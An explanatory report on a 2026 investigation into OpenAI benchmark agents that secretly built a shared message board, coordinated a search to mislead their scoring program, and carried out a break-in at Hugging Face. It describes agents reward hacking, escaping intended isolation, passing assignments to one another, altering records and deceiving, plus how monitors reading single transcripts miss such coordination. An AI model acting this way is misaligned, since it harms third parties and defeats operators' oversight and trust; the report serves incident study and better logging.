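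### Shared messages and changing objectives in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark. Each agent was meant to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared board. They sent over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened. The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

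Each agent's assigned objective was to complete one task by a specified method. A flaw in the benchmark made this impossible for many of them, and they began looking for ways to cheat before they found the board. They then used the board to divide up the search for a general way to mislead the program that scored them. The break-in resulted from that search, as agents looked for information about the scoring.

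Agents passed assignments on to other agents. The agent that started the main board gave its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a larger budget. This second agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and the agents that received them often passed parts of the work on. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received assignments that traced back to the second agent. Some models in the trading experiments also followed a drifted predecessor's record, but the agents on the board received explicit requests as well.

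Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, which is evidence that they were no longer pursuing only the objective OpenAI had assigned. Many wrote in their reasoning that the break-in was outside their task, so they hadn't forgotten that objective. But several had concluded that they would fail their own task anyway, so they had little to lose by helping. One researcher also noted that the agents' training had taught them to work with other agents in certain cases, so they may have treated messages on the board as instructions. The investigators had no mandate to test that explanation.

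A monitor reading one transcript could have seen an agent accept an assignment and act on it. The monitor would also have needed to read the board and the other agents' transcripts to find out where the assignment came from.

### Reconstructing the incident

The investigators' account changed considerably as they received more records.

| Visit | Main records |
|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts and 150,000 board entries at first; later another 200 or so transcripts and all 1.2 million entries |
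| 5–6 August | The same roughly 285 transcripts, which held only about 30% of the relevant agent activity |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts, which held a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board |

OpenAI had chosen the first transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. That is a sensible way to find the most involved agents, but it misses many that gave them information or assignments. After the second visit, Wijk and colleagues were still very unsure how sophisticated the coordination was. They also thought a recurring word on the board was the name of a project phase, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name. For that visit, OpenAI selected transcripts with a simple search for any contact with the main board.

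Messages on the board were hard to count because most of its 1.2 million entries were fragments of about 6,000 files. Only about 63,000 were identifiable messages, so counting every entry as a message would have overstated the amount of communication by a factor of about 17.

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators therefore looked for places where an agent had seen the actual time, for example in the result of a command, and estimated the times in between. If an agent saw 10:00 and then 10:30, with 60 transcript entries between them, the method would put the twentieth entry at 10:10. The method goes wrong if the agent spent most of the half hour waiting for one command to finish.

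To test the method, they hid one known time and estimated it from the others, in about 139,000 cases. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes of the true time. The worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to occur close together, so this test is weak evidence of the method's accuracy over long stretches without one. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions, and the estimates for these were within a few minutes.

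Such errors matter less for a daily timeline than for working out cause and effect. On average, a message reached the board about every seven seconds, so an error of 12 seconds could reverse the recorded order of a message and an action. An investigator would then need evidence from the transcript, such as the agent quoting the message, to show that the message came first.

Other parts of the record were missing because some agents' environments had reset during the run, which erased recent activity from their transcripts, and other transcripts ended early. To estimate how much was missing, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and had an analysis agent search for the action that wrote each one. It found the exact action for 93 messages and the agent that probably wrote six more. Given the sample size, the share of all messages with a recorded action plausibly lies between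 about 86% and 97%. The sample also can't measure activity that never produced a message on that board, and the agents used some other channels. Agents had also altered some of the records.

Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. A person would need about 250 hours to read a transcript of five million tokens. Wijk and colleagues relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which repeatedly searched every transcript for particular kinds of behaviour and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The model use would have cost about $400,000, or roughly $300 per transcript, but OpenAI provided it free.

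The analysis agents made mistakes that took the investigators some time to notice. One left a large amount of data out of an early figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One, for example, described a deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model as the analysis agents, GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators found no sign that the model had lied to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

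Their findings therefore vary in strength. The number of messages and the origin of many of them come from records that can be checked again. The agents' motives are less certain. An analysis agent classified 97 of 100 agents that joined the break-in around its busiest hour as wanting information about the scoring, but the investigators didn't have time to inspect these classifications in detail. They also didn't have time to use much of the analysis from two searches about joint projects and team structure.

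Better logs would have made some of this work unnecessary. A harness can record the time of every action, and it can number each message and record who wrote it and which agents read it. It would have to store these records where the agents cannot change them. It would still miss messages sent through a channel its designers didn't know about, which was true of the agents' board at first.

### One incident and ordinary groups

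The incident is strong evidence that objectives can spread through a group of agents via shared messages, even when the operator never intended the agents to communicate. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined the break-in. The incident is also evidence that isolation can fail without anyone planning a communication channel.

This case cannot show how often this happens. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, but the final transcripts came from those that had contact with the board, so they offer no proper comparison with agents that never found it. The conditions were also unusual. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a highly persistent research model that OpenAI hadn't intended to release. Many had impossible tasks, all were working on attacks against software, and OpenAI had deliberately turned off the filters that normally restrict such work. Five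 agents that handle a small firm's orders and invoices have different tasks and fewer partners. However, several researchers told the investigators that the models involved had been creating improvised boards since at least May, so this wasn't the first.

The investigation's scope also limits what it can establish. METR and Redwood agreed on seven questions with OpenAI, covering 26 June to 13 July. These didn't include whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators state that they noted any removal that mattered to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outside researchers affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

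Most importantly, the researchers couldn't run the main model, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. They could read what the agents did after finding the message board, but couldn't repeat a run without the board. To study ordinary groups, a researcher could give agents solvable office tasks, let half of the groups share a message board, and give one agent in every group the same mistaken instruction. If more agents acted on the mistake in the groups with a board, the messages would be the likely cause.
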